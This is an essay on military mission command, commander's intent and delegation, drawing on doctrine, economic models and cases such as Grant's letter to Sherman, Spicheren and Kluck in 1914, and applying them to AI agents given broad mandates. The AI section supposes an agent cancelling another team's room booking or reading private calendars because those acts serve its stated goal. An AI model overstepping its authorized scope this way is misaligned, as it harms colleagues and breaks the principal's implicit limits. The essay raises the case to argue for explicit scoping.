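# Commander's intent and mission command as a model for giving AI agents broad tasks

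## How armies give orders by purpose

Mission command leaves decisions to subordinates as far as the situation allows. In a short statement called the commander's intent, the commander tells them the purpose of an operation and the conditions that should exist when it ends, known as the end state. The subordinates work out most of the method themselves. The intent matters most when the plan no longer fits the situation, because a subordinate who knows the purpose can still choose a useful action when the prescribed one has become impossible or pointless. Prussian officers developed the practice in the nineteenth century, and American, British and Australian forces adopted versions of it in the late twentieth.

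### Grant's letter to Sherman

On 4 April 1864, during the American Civil War, Ulysses S. Grant, who had just taken command of all the Union armies, wrote to William T. Sherman, the general in charge of Union forces in the west. The U.S. Army's doctrine manual *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019) reprints parts of the letter as a model. Grant wanted every part of the army to work together and move towards a common centre. Sherman was to move against Joseph E. Johnston's Confederate army, break it up, and then push as far as he could into the enemy's interior, doing all the damage he could to its war resources. Grant gave him no plan of campaign, only "the work it is desirable to have done", and left him to do it in his own way. He asked Sherman to send him his plan of operation as early as possible.

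Sherman replied on 10 April. He sent the plan and restated Grant's purpose in his own words: hit Johnston, damage the enemy's resources, and let no side issue draw him off the main design. He also promised to keep Johnston too busy to send any part of his force against Grant or Nathaniel Banks, another Union general. An order to break up Johnston's army doesn't by itself require anyone to keep that army busy for the sake of commanders hundreds of miles away. The promise makes sense only as part of the common plan, so it showed Grant that Sherman had understood it.

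Most of the basic vocabulary fits this exchange. Grant's letter is a mission order, which states the result to be attained but not how to attain it. Had he listed the roads, the dates and the sequence of attacks, he would have written a detailed order, which prescribes the steps as well as the result. Sherman's reply served as what soldiers now call a backbrief, in which a subordinate explains, before acting, how he or she means to carry out the order. The two men had fought together for two years, and Grant could count on Sherman to know, without written instructions, what he expected of an army on the march and what he would not tolerate. The expectations, values and limits that a commander holds but does not state are called implicit intent.

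These labels all came after the letters, and the Army chose the letters because they fit the labels. The letters illustrate orders by purpose well, but they are weak evidence that such orders work, since two generals who knew each other this well might have succeeded with almost any wording.

### What an intent contains

The U.S. Army takes its definition of commander's intent from joint doctrine, which all the American services share. An intent briefly states the purpose of the operation and the military end state the commander wants. It should enable subordinates to achieve that result on their own, even if events depart from the plan and no new orders reach them. Commanders may choose their own format, but an intent usually has three parts.

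The purpose explains how the unit's operation serves the larger operation around it. Under doctrine, a commander should not simply repeat the reason in the unit's own mission statement, because the subordinate already has that reason and needs the one a level above it. Key tasks are things the force as a whole must do to reach the end state, such as controlling a piece of ground or having a certain effect on the enemy, and are not assignments to particular units. The commander gives a reason for each one, so that a subordinate whose plan has collapsed can tell which of them still matter. The end state describes the friendly force in relation to the enemy, the terrain and the civilian population.

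Grant's letter has a clear purpose (all the Union armies pressing at once) and clear key tasks (break up Johnston's army, get into the interior, ruin the enemy's war resources), but its end state is vague. In the passages the Army reprints, Grant did not specify a line on the map or a date. The closest he came to telling Sherman where to stop was "as far as you can."

An intent should be short. By the U.S. Army's rule of thumb, anything longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long, and soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it. Commanders write it themselves and, where they can, deliver it in person so that subordinates can ask about anything unclear. The Army's manual quotes William Slim, the British field marshal who fought the Burma campaign in the Second World War. Slim supposed that dozens of operation orders had gone out in his name. He left the writing to people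 who did it better, but always drafted the paragraph on the intention himself.

The commander's intent also sets the limits within which subordinates may act on their own initiative once an operation is under way. A purpose alone sets those limits poorly. The instruction to Sherman to "inflict all the damage you can" defined success but gave him almost no guidance on which kinds of damage would go too far. American doctrine addresses this separately by requiring commanders at every level to ensure that their soldiers follow the law of war, the rules of engagement (the standing rules on when and how they may use force) and the Army's own ethic. These prohibitions always apply, so a mission order need not repeat them.

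### Nesting

Each commander's intent has to fit within the intent of the commander two levels up, which the Army calls nesting. A platoon of a few dozen soldiers belongs to a company, and the company belongs to a battalion, so the platoon leader should know what the company and battalion commanders each want.

An invented example shows why knowing the intent one level up isn't enough. A battalion has to get its vehicles across a river by nightfall, so the company commander orders a platoon to seize a bridge and hold it. The platoon arrives and finds that the bridge has collapsed into the river. A platoon leader who knows only that the company wants the bridge can do nothing but report and wait, while one who also knows that the battalion needs to cross by dark can start looking for a ford.

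The rule that troops two echelons below the issuing commander must understand the intent is older than the current manual. *Commander's Intent* (Straight, 1996), published in the Air Force's professional journal, traces it to the Army's 1993 field manual on operations. The Marine Corps taught the rule as well. When time was short, Marine schools taught students to give only the end state, in a sentence beginning "Final result desired is".

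Straight, an Air Force officer, wanted to know why his own service gave commander's intent so little attention. He searched a library of doctrine from 1994 and found the term in 9 of 25 selected Army publications, 10 of 54 from the Marine Corps and 4 of 31 from the Air Force. He attributed the difference to the chain of command. In an army, each commander picks objectives for the commanders below, so intent can be passed down and restated at each level. In the air, one operations centre chose the targets for the whole theatre and assigned missions directly to pairs of fighters, bypassing the wing and squadron commanders who might have restated its purpose. Even so, the centre told crews what to hit and when but left them to decide how, and flight leaders routinely gave something very like an intent in their briefings before take-off. Straight was arguing for a change, and the Air Force he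 described is thirty years old. But he is still right in general that nested intent requires a series of people who each turn a larger purpose into a smaller one.

### Writing the order, and departing from it

The U.S. Army describes a mission order as a technique for writing ordinary orders, which keep their standard five paragraphs (situation, mission, execution, sustainment, and command and signal). Each task still includes who, what, when, where and why, with the most emphasis on why. The order leaves out how, because that is for the subordinate to decide. It also leaves out anything that the unit's standing procedures already cover or that everyone in the force can be expected to know. A mission order can therefore be brief only because the force has already agreed on so much.

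The right amount of detail in orders varies, even within one operation. In an air assault, where helicopters put infantry down near an objective, the flight and landing need precise timing, so the orders for them are detailed. The plan for the ground fighting that follows can be much looser. The level of control is how much a commander decides centrally rather than leaving to subordinates. Commanders set it for each operation by weighing factors such as risk, training and how closely units must synchronise.

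The German word for the opposite method is Befehlstaktik, or command tactics. The glossary of The Forge, an Australian defence website for professional military education, defines it as giving the recipient the type and scope of the action, the means, places, routes and times, and everything else needed to carry it out. If the situation changes so much that the order no longer works, the recipient has to report back and wait for a new one.

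Mission command requires subordinates to use disciplined initiative rather than wait for new orders. This means acting on their own, beyond or against the letter of the order, to achieve the commander's intent and within its limits. The U.S. Army treats this as a duty and specifies how to carry it out. Subordinates follow the order and the plan until they realise that these no longer suit the situation, because the enemy has done something unforeseen, a new or more serious threat has appeared, or an opportunity has opened that is better than the original plan. They then consider whether acting would further the higher commander's intent and whether it is worth the risk of disrupting the coordination of the wider operation. If there is time, they tell the commander what has changed and what they recommend, so that the commander can adjust other units. If they can't reach the commander, or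 the opportunity is about to pass, they must depart from the order and report as soon as they can.

A subordinate who is unsure whether to call the commander or seize a fleeting opportunity should act, so long as the action stays within the intent. In everyday routine, subordinates likewise report what they mean to do and then do it unless the commander expressly forbids it. The 1941 field regulations prescribed heavier censure for inaction and missed opportunities than for errors of judgment. These rules rest on the belief that hesitation in combat usually does more harm than a mistaken action. In work where a mistake does serious harm and a delay does little, the same reasoning would favour asking.

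Armies also differ in how much freedom they give subordinates. According to The Forge, German subordinates may question the objective, ask for more resources or a different timetable, and disregard guidance they judge inconsistent with the situation. Australian soldiers work under a philosophy borrowed from the German one, but Australian law requires them to follow lawful orders and gives them no such latitude. The Forge article concludes that few Australians really practise the German method.

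### The seven principles

The U.S. Army names seven principles on which mission command depends.

- Competence: commanders, subordinates and teams have to be good at their jobs. Commanders keep assessing how good, and delegate accordingly.
- Mutual trust: each side is confident that the other is reliable and able. A subordinate who expects the commander to stand behind an honest decision is readier to make one.
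- Shared understanding: people hold a common picture of the situation, the purpose and the problem. It starts with common schooling and vocabulary, and it decays if they stop talking.
- Commander's intent: everyone knows the purpose and the end state, and so knows both the aim and the limits of their freedom.
- Mission orders: commanders assign results and leave the method alone.
- Disciplined initiative: subordinates must act when the order no longer fits, and must keep to the intent when they do.
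- Risk acceptance: commanders estimate risks, reduce what they can and knowingly take the rest. Committing a force without reasonable information about the outcome is, in the Army's terms, a gamble, and commanders avoid it.

A commander can write an intent and a mission order in an afternoon, but competence, trust and shared understanding take years to build. The Army concedes that there are few shortcuts to trust, which grows out of common experience. In a large war, though, units change hands so often that commanders may have to direct strangers. American doctrine then has them settle for assuming that newcomers have a basic level of competence, because everyone has learned the same doctrine and professional language. Commanders revise that assumption if it proves wrong.

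### Who answers for the result

Commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility. In the U.S. Army's version of this rule, subordinates answer to their commander for how they use the authority they receive, and the commander alone answers for what the subordinates do. Elsewhere, the Army's manual gives subordinates "both responsibility and authority" to fulfil the intent. Responsibility there means a duty to pursue the intent, and the commander still answers to superiors if the pursuit goes wrong.

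Commanders who use mission orders must still supervise, checking on subordinates and stepping in with direction when needed. They work out in advance which decisions they will keep for themselves. They are supposed to identify and reduce risk, including ethical risk, at their own level as far as possible, and not pass hard choices down to people with less information and less power to change the circumstances. They do this partly by giving subordinates fewer tasks, and enough information, forces, materiel and time for the tasks they have. Commanders also back subordinates who make good-faith mistakes in training, before the unit goes into combat, because people punished for a reasonable attempt learn to wait for instructions.

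Some other armies divide responsibility differently. In the German system, as The Forge describes it, superior and subordinate share both responsibility for failure and credit for success. The argument is that it's unfair to hold subordinates responsible for a task they have no right to question, adjust or refuse. The Forge also reports a common complaint among Australians that mission command lets commanders offload responsibility onto subordinates, but rejects it. Under the American rule, a commander who did that would be violating doctrine.

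### From Jena to the current manual

The Prussian army began to rethink command after Napoleon routed it at Jena in 1806. Gerhard von Scharnhorst, August von Gneisenau and later Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the general staff from 1857, recognised that officers in the field often knew more about a battle than the staff directing it. Moltke held that no plan could be certain beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. He thought a commander who kept intervening did others' work for them, ruined their effectiveness, and took on more than he could do. After the wars of 1864, 1866 and 1870, the German army wrote his ideas into its regulations of 1888. The method was called Auftragstaktik, roughly "mission tactics".

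American regulations of 1905 told officers to stress the objective and leave the means open, but wider American adoption came much later. According to War on the Rocks' *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (2025), American officers of different generations looked to different models, and after the Second World War the generals William DePuy and Donn Starry took the German army's outnumbered defence on the Eastern Front as theirs. Straight dates serious Army and Marine Corps interest to the early 1980s. In *Emerging Disruptive Technologies And Mission Command Principles*, Berntsen, Hürlimann and Kern (2026) interpret the Army's 1993 operations manual as an institutional correction in favour of mission command, after a few years in which new technology had both helped and hindered the practice. By then the idea also had British advocates, and Australia adopted it from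 the Americans and the British during the 1990s.

The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2012) gave the term a manual of its own, but by then the Army was using the words for a philosophy, a staff function and the computer systems that supported it. According to *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* (Stenson and Crisco, 2019), the 2019 edition cleared up the confusion by restoring "command and control" as the general term and keeping "mission command" for one approach to it, which empowers subordinates to decide and act to a degree "appropriate to the situation". That edition still appears to be current, although the Army has since closed the Mission Command Center of Excellence, where the manual's drafters worked. *Combined Arms Command inactivates Mission Command Center of Excellence* (Stenson, 2026) reports that the center's people and duties moved elsewhere in the same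 command on 30 June 2026. Units may not always follow the doctrine in practice. Soon after the 2019 edition appeared, War Room, the Army War College's online journal, noted that students at the college saw garrison bureaucracy as an obstacle.

### Goals and steps for an AI agent

Military writers on AI and mission command often picture AI as an adviser. An article in War on the Rocks describes an imagined infantry company in 2028 whose algorithms propose places to engage the enemy, while human platoon leaders refine the proposals and issue the orders. An AI agent can also receive orders. An AI agent is an AI model that plans and takes a series of actions toward a goal, using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a company's email.

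A person can instruct an agent in either of the two ways that Grant could have instructed Sherman. An office manager who needs to get a project team together might tell the agent to cancel the room on Monday, book the large room for Tuesday at ten, and send a particular message to forty people. If the large room is already taken on Tuesday, these instructions don't cover what to do next, so the agent must ask or guess. Or she might give the agent a broad mandate, an instruction that sets a goal and leaves most of the method to the agent. She could say that the whole team has to hear the budget decision together before the contracts go out on Friday, and ask the agent to find a way. If the large room is taken, the agent can then try another room, another day or a video call. The manager can also ask to see the plan first, as Grant did.

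The same mandate also permits actions she never pictured. The agent might cancel another team's booking or read people's private calendars to find a free hour, and both would serve the goal as she wrote it. A longtime colleague would know her implicit intent and rule these out without being told. With an agent, she may have to spell out the scope, meaning the systems, data, resources and kinds of action it is authorized to use. For example, she might let it see when people are busy but not open their calendar entries, and book empty rooms but not take anyone else's.

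## When a stated purpose works better than detailed orders

The office manager's list of steps fails if the large room is taken. If she already knows the room is free, though, the list is less risky than a broad mandate. Officers face the same choice whenever they write an order, and the case for mission command rests on the belief that conditions in war usually differ from what a detailed order assumes.

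### The argument from uncertainty

The U.S. Army expects plans to run into events nobody foresaw. The enemy does something unexpected, a road is impassable, or units use up their supplies faster than the staff calculated. Better planning helps only up to a point, because the enemy will react to whatever the force does.

The person on the spot also tends to know more about the situation. The platoon leader at the collapsed bridge can see how fast the river is running and whether anyone is shooting from the far bank, while the battalion commander knows only what the platoon has had time to report.

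Even a well-informed commander couldn't make every decision in time, because there are too many. The Army wants senior commanders to focus on the future, preparing alternatives in case the plan fails and working out the operations that should follow it. Choosing fords for platoons takes attention away from that work.

None of these points alone is enough to justify delegating. If surprises were the only difficulty, the commander could send out a revised plan. If the subordinate also saw more than the commander, he could report what he saw and wait for an answer. Delegation works better when the answer would come too late, or when there are too many reports to answer. The American regulations of 1905 already told officers to avoid detailed instructions when an order would take a long time to arrive, or when its writer couldn't foresee the circumstances in which the recipient would carry it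 out.

Hill and Niemi (2017) explain in *The Trouble with Mission Command* that some local information is lost at each level of a hierarchy. A higher headquarters can therefore decide at once with what it has, and probably decide worse, or it can spend time recovering what the local commander already knows, and decide late.

Hill, a professor at the U.S. Army War College, and Niemi, an Army colonel, restate the argument to dispute it. They think its supporters overemphasize speed. George Custer decided quickly and on his own authority at the Little Bighorn, and lost. The Roman commander Fabius saved Rome from Hannibal by prolonging the war and refusing a decisive battle. A side has less need for quick decisions by junior leaders if it can slow the enemy down, as special operations teams do when they isolate a target before a raid.

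Hill and Niemi also doubt that the historical record supports delegation as clearly as the Army believes. A Macedonian phalanx worked only while it stayed in formation, so its men couldn't act on their own judgment. In the seventeenth century, Gustavus Adolphus of Sweden put his infantry under tighter control to mass its musket fire, often with decisive success. Hill and Niemi conclude that both central and dispersed control can work, depending on the technology and the enemy.

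Their most serious objection concerns information, because most of the argument depends on the local commander knowing more. In 2012 General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that no command technology had ever overcome the fog of war. Hill and Niemi reply that he left out the word "yet". A distant headquarters can now watch a battle live and pick up electronic signals that no soldier on the ground could perceive. They distinguish awareness (knowing what is happening) from understanding (knowing why and what to do about it). As awareness becomes easier to get, they argue, an army should give each decision to whoever understands the situation best and can still act in time. That may be a battalion commander at the front or a staff officer far behind it.

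But a better view from above has not always led to better command. In *Re-conceptualizing Command and Control* (2002), the Canadian defence scientists Pigeau and McCann repeat the historian Martin van Creveld's description of the Vietnam War, in which a company commander in a firefight might have his battalion commander circling overhead in a helicopter, the brigade commander a thousand feet or so above that, and the division commander higher still. Pigeau and McCann don't think such close supervision is always wrong, but they use the example to show how technology encourages it. *Balancing Between Operating by Instructions and Operating by Intent*, from Singapore's Ministry of Defence, raises the same worry about the country's new networks and sensors, and asks whether people on the ground might decide better if they had the same information as their commanders. Modern communications weaken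 the claim that only the local commander can see what is happening, but they can send the wider picture down as easily as they send the local one up.

### What calls for tighter control

The Army accepts that the argument doesn't always hold. It says commanders should allow as much freedom as the acceptable level of risk permits, and keep adjusting it during the operation. Several of the factors they weigh concern the consequences of a mistake: the level of risk, legal and ethical uncertainty, and the rules of engagement. Others concern the subordinates, including their training, the unit's cohesion, how far the commander trusts them and how much of the picture they share. Commanders also consider how closely units must synchronise, what the enemy can do, and what limits their own superiors have set. They also use the Army's standard checklist, which covers the mission, the enemy, terrain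 and weather, the troops and time available, and civilians. The Army gives no formula for combining these factors and treats the choice as part of the art of command.

Breaches, air assaults and river crossings under combat conditions call for tight control. In a breach, a force clears a way through a minefield or other obstacle. The smoke has to be in place before the engineers start work, and the covering fire has to lift before the assault troops go through. Each unit's best move depends mainly on what the other units are doing, and the commander who wrote the schedule knows that better than anyone on the ground. When a force pursues a retreating enemy or advances to find one, each unit's best move depends on what the enemy does in front of it, so a tight schedule would make it miss opportunities. Even in a breach, subordinates still have to act on the intent if the orders stop making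 sense.

In what they call flexive command, Hill and Niemi would move decisions up the chain of command when failure has strategic consequences, learning from mistakes means heavy losses, there are few operations to watch, or the problem itself is hard. They would move decisions down when events move quickly, communications are poor, many operations are running at once, or reports leave out much of what matters locally.

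A complicated problem can be a reason for either central or local control. When the astronauts of the damaged Apollo 13 spacecraft needed to improvise an air filter, they turned to engineers in mission control, because nobody on board had the expertise to design one. In Normandy, a soldier thought of fitting steel prongs to a tank so that it could break through hedgerows. His local commander let him try the idea, and it worked. General Omar Bradley heard about it, and the prongs soon became standard. Hill and Niemi conclude that hard problems need many people working on them with some freedom to experiment, whether at headquarters or spread across the front.

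Hill and Niemi were criticizing the doctrine before 2019, and the 2019 edition moved partway toward their view by narrowing the definition of mission command. They still disagree with the Army about the starting point. The Army gives subordinates freedom by default, and a commander restricts it when there is a reason to. Hill and Niemi want no default and would first ask who understands the situation best.

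### The trade-off in numbers

Economists study the same choice as a problem of delegation. The principal has authority, while the other party, which economists call the agent, has better information but somewhat different aims. Bengt Holmström began this line of work in 1977.

Suppose a battalion has to cross a river, and the best time to cross is equally likely to be any time between midnight and noon. The commander's loss is the square of the number of hours between the actual and best crossing times, so a one-hour miss gives a loss of 1 and a three-hour miss gives a loss of 9. If the commander has to fix the time in advance, 6 a.m. minimizes the average loss. That average is 12, the variance of a uniform distribution over 12 hours (12²/12).

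Now suppose the battalion's officer knows exactly when to cross once he reaches the river, but always prefers to cross *b* hours later than the commander would want, perhaps to rest the troops. If the commander leaves the decision to him, he crosses *b* hours late every time, and the loss is *b* squared. Delegation beats the fixed order as long as *b* squared is less than 12, so *b* must be below about 3.5 hours.

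The officer may also misread the river. If his errors average zero with a variance of 4, so that he is typically about two hours off, the loss becomes *b* squared plus 4, and *b* now has to stay below about 2.8 hours.

The commander's uncertainty matters as much as the officer's faults. If the commander already knows that the right hour lies between 4 and 8, a fixed order at 6 loses only 1.3 on average, and an officer with perfect sight is worth trusting only if his preference is within about 1.2 hours of the commander's. If live video let the commander estimate the right hour from headquarters with an error variance of 3, that limit would be 1.7 hours, and the officer who misreads the river would do worse than the commander's own order even if he shared the commander's preference exactly.

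The example also separates two things that officers often call trust. An officer may be loyal but read rivers badly, or read them well but pursue a different goal. Either fault can justify a detailed order, but training reduces the first and a clear statement of purpose reduces the second. In this model, a good commander's intent is an easy way to reduce *b*.

The commander might instead ask the officer for the right hour and then decide. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares delegation with this kind of consultation and finds that the principal does better to delegate, as long as the conflict of aims isn't too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. An officer who wants to cross late has a motive to shade his report. Suppose *b* is 2. If the commander always orders the hour the officer names, the officer will name one two hours too late, and the commander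 has in effect delegated. If the commander starts subtracting two hours, the officer will add more. The most informative report the commander can rely on is crude: "early" if the right hour is before 2, and "late" otherwise. The commander then orders a crossing at 1 or at 7. If the right hour is exactly 2, the officer wants to cross at 4, which is equally far from both orders. If it is earlier he prefers 1, and if it is later he prefers 7, so he has no reason to lie.

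| Arrangement (officer sees the right hour but prefers to cross 2 hours later) | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Commander fixes the time at 6 | 12 |
| Officer reports "early" or "late", commander decides | 7 |
| Officer decides freely | 4 |
| Officer decides, but may not cross after 10 | 3.1 |

Consultation would work much better if the officer's preference came from a misunderstanding. An officer who wrongly thinks the commander wants a late crossing has no reason to hide what he sees, and a short conversation will correct him. Armies rely on the backbrief partly because they expect subordinates to share the aim once they understand it. Dessein's result applies when the two would still have different aims after talking. He also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. Presumably a subordinate who expects a veto shapes his proposal to avoid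 it, so the proposal contains less of what he knows.

Holmström studied delegation within limits, as in the last line of the table. The ban on crossing after 10 affects the officer's choice only when the right hour is later than 8, which is when an officer who leans late would otherwise go furthest past the commander's estimate of what could be right. The ban reduces flexibility late in the morning but still lowers the average loss. This is a small reason to give a purpose and a limit together. The best limit depends on which way the subordinate leans, though, and a commander who doesn't know that can set one that makes things worse.

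Squaring the miss penalizes large errors heavily, but it leaves out harm that nobody can undo. Suppose crossing more than six hours from the right time would destroy the battalion. A fixed order to cross at 6 can never miss by that much. An officer with no bias, whose errors follow a bell curve with a variance of 4, would do so about once in 370 crossings. Delegating to him reduces the loss by 8 on average, so it remains the better choice unless destroying the battalion counts as a loss of more than roughly 3,000, about 250 times the average loss from the fixed order. Some losses are that bad, and the commander is unlikely to know that the figure is one in 370, because he can learn almost nothing about an error that rare from a few dozen successful crossings.

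The example has only one officer, so it also leaves out synchronisation. If two battalions must cross together and each officer misreads the river independently with a variance of 4, the squared gap between their crossing times will average 8. A fixed order, even a poor one, brings them to the river at the same hour. Subordinates who all make the same error, as copies of one AI model might, would also cross together, but at the wrong time.

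### What the order leaves unsaid

Pigeau and McCann doubt that people simply carry out fixed orders, the assumption that has made such orders look safe so far. They point to the work-to-rule, a form of industrial protest in which employees do exactly what their written duties require and nothing else. This slows production because businesses depend on people solving many small problems that no rule covers. The workers could still solve those problems but are no longer willing to. A detailed order also depends on the recipient's willingness to fill its gaps.

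In other work, Pigeau and McCann separate implicit intent, the kind that Grant could leave out of his letter to Sherman, from explicit intent, which is the stated objective and everything the commander says to explain it. One of their examples is an order to secure an area so that relief workers can operate there. The commander may name the roads to keep open and the date by which they have to be safe. She probably won't add that the troops shouldn't take the relief agency's trucks for themselves, or shell a village to silence one sniper. She couldn't list every such instruction before the operation has to begin.

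Implicit intent guides subordinates by ruling out options. When a crowd blocks the road, it rules out most of the things the platoon could do, without specifying which of the rest to choose. Pigeau and McCann describe this as narrowing an unlimited set of possible solutions. Principles that apply to every mission do much of the narrowing in advance, because a force that considers only legal, professional and ethical solutions has already discarded most of the bad ones.

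Commanders can share explicit intent through conversation, including questions and answers. Implicit intent passes between people mainly through what Pigeau and McCann call socialization, the long process of living, training and working together. They came to think that subordinates also need enough reasoning ability for the task, because they will be deciding alone, and that they need a similar commitment to the mission. The work-to-rule shows why commitment matters, since the workers know what their employer wants but choose not to do it.

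Pigeau and McCann argue that authority should rise and fall with competence and responsibility. Responsibility here means both a willingness to answer for the result and a sense of duty towards it. Giving a new recruit wide authority is risky, but giving an experienced officer too little leads to boredom and poor motivation. They call it dangerous to have power without being willing to answer for its use, and ineffectual to feel responsible without having the power to act. Hill and Niemi give the point about motivation less weight, and respond to the claim that officers resent micromanagement by arguing that defeat and death are worse for morale.

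### Discretion and trust

Legal philosophers face a related problem, because legislatures also give instructions that people must apply to cases the legislature never imagined. Scott Shapiro argues in *Legality* (2011) that laws are plans, or something very like plans. A plan can't settle everything, and a review in the online magazine Law & Liberty quotes his remark that the creators of a plan "necessarily delegate a certain degree of interpretive freedom to their audience". Shapiro adds that the amount of freedom should match the trust on which the plan depends.

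Crocker (2011) explains in *Whom Should You Trust* that when planners assign roles, they judge how competent each person is and how likely to act in good faith, and they give more discretion to those they trust more. Shapiro calls this pattern an economy of trust. For example, when the US Congress wants clean air, it can write detailed rules itself or set broad aims and leave the details to an agency with expert staff. Someone who reads the plan later should respect that choice, allowing latitude where the planners gave it and reading strictly where they were suspicious. Reopening those judgments in each case would undo what the plan was supposed to settle.

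A subordinate given a page of exact instructions might infer that the commander doesn't trust him to improvise, and so be slower to depart from them. Detail in military orders is weak evidence of distrust, though. An air assault has a precise timetable because the helicopters need one, even if the commander trusts the pilots completely. A subordinate can't tell from the detail alone whether it reflects distrust, a need for synchronisation or an anxious staff, so a commander who writes a detailed order would do well to give the reason.

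Crocker accepts that trust matters but objects to deciding in advance how much to trust people. Planners sometimes distrust people so much that they can't do their jobs, and this becomes clear only later, in practice. He asks why the people carrying out a plan should follow a reconstruction of the planners' old attitudes when they could use judgments formed during the work. He thinks plans often work better as rough guides. He also thinks Shapiro has described an economy of distrust, since most of the machinery Shapiro describes exists to cope with people who might not do their part.

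The Army's instruction to keep reassessing the level of control is closer to Crocker's position on this point, but Shapiro's has some merit in a chain of command. Shapiro allows plans to change when someone with the authority to change them does so. A commander who has watched a platoon leader handle two hard crossings well can give him more freedom on the third. If the platoon leader could give himself that freedom, his orders would stop limiting him whenever he felt confident, and confidence is a poor guide to whether he has judged the river correctly.

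## Four historical cases of subordinates acting on intent

Armies teach initiative largely through stories about officers who used it, and historians still argue over whether some of those officers served their commander's purpose or their own. Two of the best-known stories come from the German army, in 1870 and 1914. In the third case, American soldiers in Iraq killed prisoners in 2006 and said that their colonel's orders allowed it. In the fourth, a former SS officer taught delegation to West German managers after the Second World War, and a French historian has argued that the freedom he offered them was another way of making them obey.

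### Spicheren, 1870

At the start of the Franco-Prussian War, Moltke the Elder planned to trap the French army just inside its own border. Second Army, under Prince Friedrich Karl of Prussia, would meet the French head-on and hold them in place while the smaller First Army, under Karl Friedrich von Steinmetz, struck their flank. If First Army attacked early, the French might retreat before anyone could get behind them.

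*Initiative Within the Philosophy of Auftragstaktik* (Sonnenberger, 2015) reprints the telegram that Moltke's headquarters sent Steinmetz on 3 August. Moltke ordered Steinmetz to gather his army around Tholey, some way north of the border, and told him that the two armies would fight the coming battle together. He ended the telegram by saying that he intended a general offensive.

Steinmetz, who was 73 and had made his name fighting the Austrians in 1866, marched straight at the French along roads that Moltke had reserved for Second Army. His columns disrupted its supplies and cut its main body off from the troops it had sent ahead.

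On 6 August one of Steinmetz's divisions, under Georg von Kameke, reached the river Saar at Saarbrücken and found that the French had left the heights beside the town. Kameke asked his corps commander whether he should cross and take them, and the commander told him to use his own judgment. Once across, he saw French troops on higher ground around the village of Spicheren. According to *Battle of Spicheren*, an encyclopedia article, he took them for the rear guard of a retreating army and ordered an all-out attack. He was attacking Charles Frossard's entire corps, about 27,000 men with 90 guns.

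The attack came close to disaster. Other Prussian generals heard the guns and marched towards them without waiting for orders, including some from Second Army who had no duty to Kameke. One of them was Constantin von Alvensleben, whom the Prussian king had decorated for advancing without orders at the battle of Königgrätz in 1866. By evening about 37,000 Germans had joined the fight. A fresh division threatened Frossard's line of retreat, and he withdrew. Several French divisions had been near enough to help him, but none arrived in time.

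The Germans won and took some 2,100 prisoners, though about 4,500 of their own men were killed or wounded, against fewer than 2,000 on the French side. But the French fell back towards Metz, and Moltke lost his chance to surround them at the border. Michael Howard, the British historian of the war, concluded that Moltke's own subordinates were more likely to upset his plans than the French were.

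Moltke then tightened his control. He switched from general directives to direct orders and let only the royal headquarters assign or change the armies' roads. He controlled First and Second Armies this way after 11 August, while Third Army, further south, kept its freedom. Steinmetz tried to preserve his own freedom by concealing where his headquarters was. At Gravelotte on 18 August, he ordered a frontal attack before the start of the flanking attack that was supposed to decide the battle. Sonnenberger calls the result an unnecessary slaughter. In September, after Steinmetz had quarrelled again over whose orders he had to take, the king relieved him of command and made him a governor in the east, then promoted him to field marshal the next year.

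Steinmetz's defenders can point out that Moltke's orders were not always clear. Before the fighting of 14 August, Moltke told Steinmetz to work closely with Second Army, but also not to concentrate his force until he knew where the French were, and to expect to pass either north or south of Metz. The case for Steinmetz is much weaker on the move to the Saar, because Moltke's headquarters explained the plan to him several times and he could have asked about it by telegraph.

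The Prussian General Staff later published a study of these events that passed no judgment on Steinmetz. Instead, it set out to justify Moltke's direct orders, citing the need to coordinate several armies. It also defended the assault on the Spicheren hills as necessary to protect the river crossing. Moltke himself had criticized the frontier battles soon after the war, but the study omitted his criticism.

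The German army's current rule for departing from a mission is much like the American one. Subordinates ask whether the commander would have given the same mission had he known how the situation would develop. Kameke's decision at the river passes this test, since Moltke would surely have wanted the empty heights. At Spicheren, the supposed change was a French retreat, which Kameke had only guessed at. Nothing fundamental had changed for Steinmetz, who disagreed with the plan or disliked his small part in it.

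### Kluck passes Paris, 1914

In August 1914 the German army sent its right wing through Belgium to outflank the French. Alexander von Kluck's First Army was on the far right, with Karl von Bülow's Second Army and Max von Hausen's Third Army to its left. Moltke the Younger, a nephew of the general who defeated France in 1870, directed them from Koblenz and later from Luxembourg.

Sonnenberger (2014), in *Mission Command During the War of Movement in World War I*, argues that Germany's 1914 plan needed a different balance between initiative and coordination than the war of 1870. In 1870 the German armies had looked for the enemy, and a commander who made contact could expect neighbouring forces to converge on the fight. In 1914 the armies had to advance side by side on a schedule, so a general who marched off towards the best opportunity left a gap in the line. Sonnenberger found no sign that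 German officers had discussed this difference, and the 1910 revision of the manual for senior commanders, which the elder Moltke had shaped in 1869, did not account for it.

The right wing's commanders didn't agree about what they were trying to do. On 17 August Moltke put Bülow in charge of Kluck's army as well as his own, apparently without discussing the reasons with either man. Bülow wanted the armies to help each other surround the French troops in front of them. Kluck thought his army had the larger task of getting around the end of the whole enemy line. After crossing the river Sambre, Kluck decided he was no longer under Bülow's command. Headquarters had to tell him that he still was, and he protested. The two generals had attended the same conference on 17 August but seem to have left without settling these questions.

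On 27 August Moltke made Kluck independent again and directed him southwest, west of the river Oise, to protect the right flank of the whole advance and support Second Army if necessary. Three days later Kluck turned south to help Bülow, which put him on course to pass east of Paris. Tuchman, in *The Guns of August*, attributes the turn mainly to his belief that the French were already beaten and had only to be rounded up. Kluck claimed that he told headquarters and that Moltke approved. Sonnenberger believes him, because Moltke soon afterwards approved a similar turn by Third Army and told its commander that Second Army would link up with it. The German official history connects that approval to Third Army's change of direction, which would have required its neighbours to turn too.

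During the night of 2 September, Kluck received a wireless message, which he quotes in *Alexander von Kluck on the First Battle of the Marne, September 1914*. According to the message, Moltke intended to drive the French away from Paris towards the southeast. Kluck's First Army was to "follow in echelon behind the Second Army" and be responsible for protecting the flank of the armies. In echelon means staggered, behind and to one side, so that Kluck's troops could turn to face anything that came out of Paris. Kluck took the message as evidence that Moltke had approved his earlier turn.

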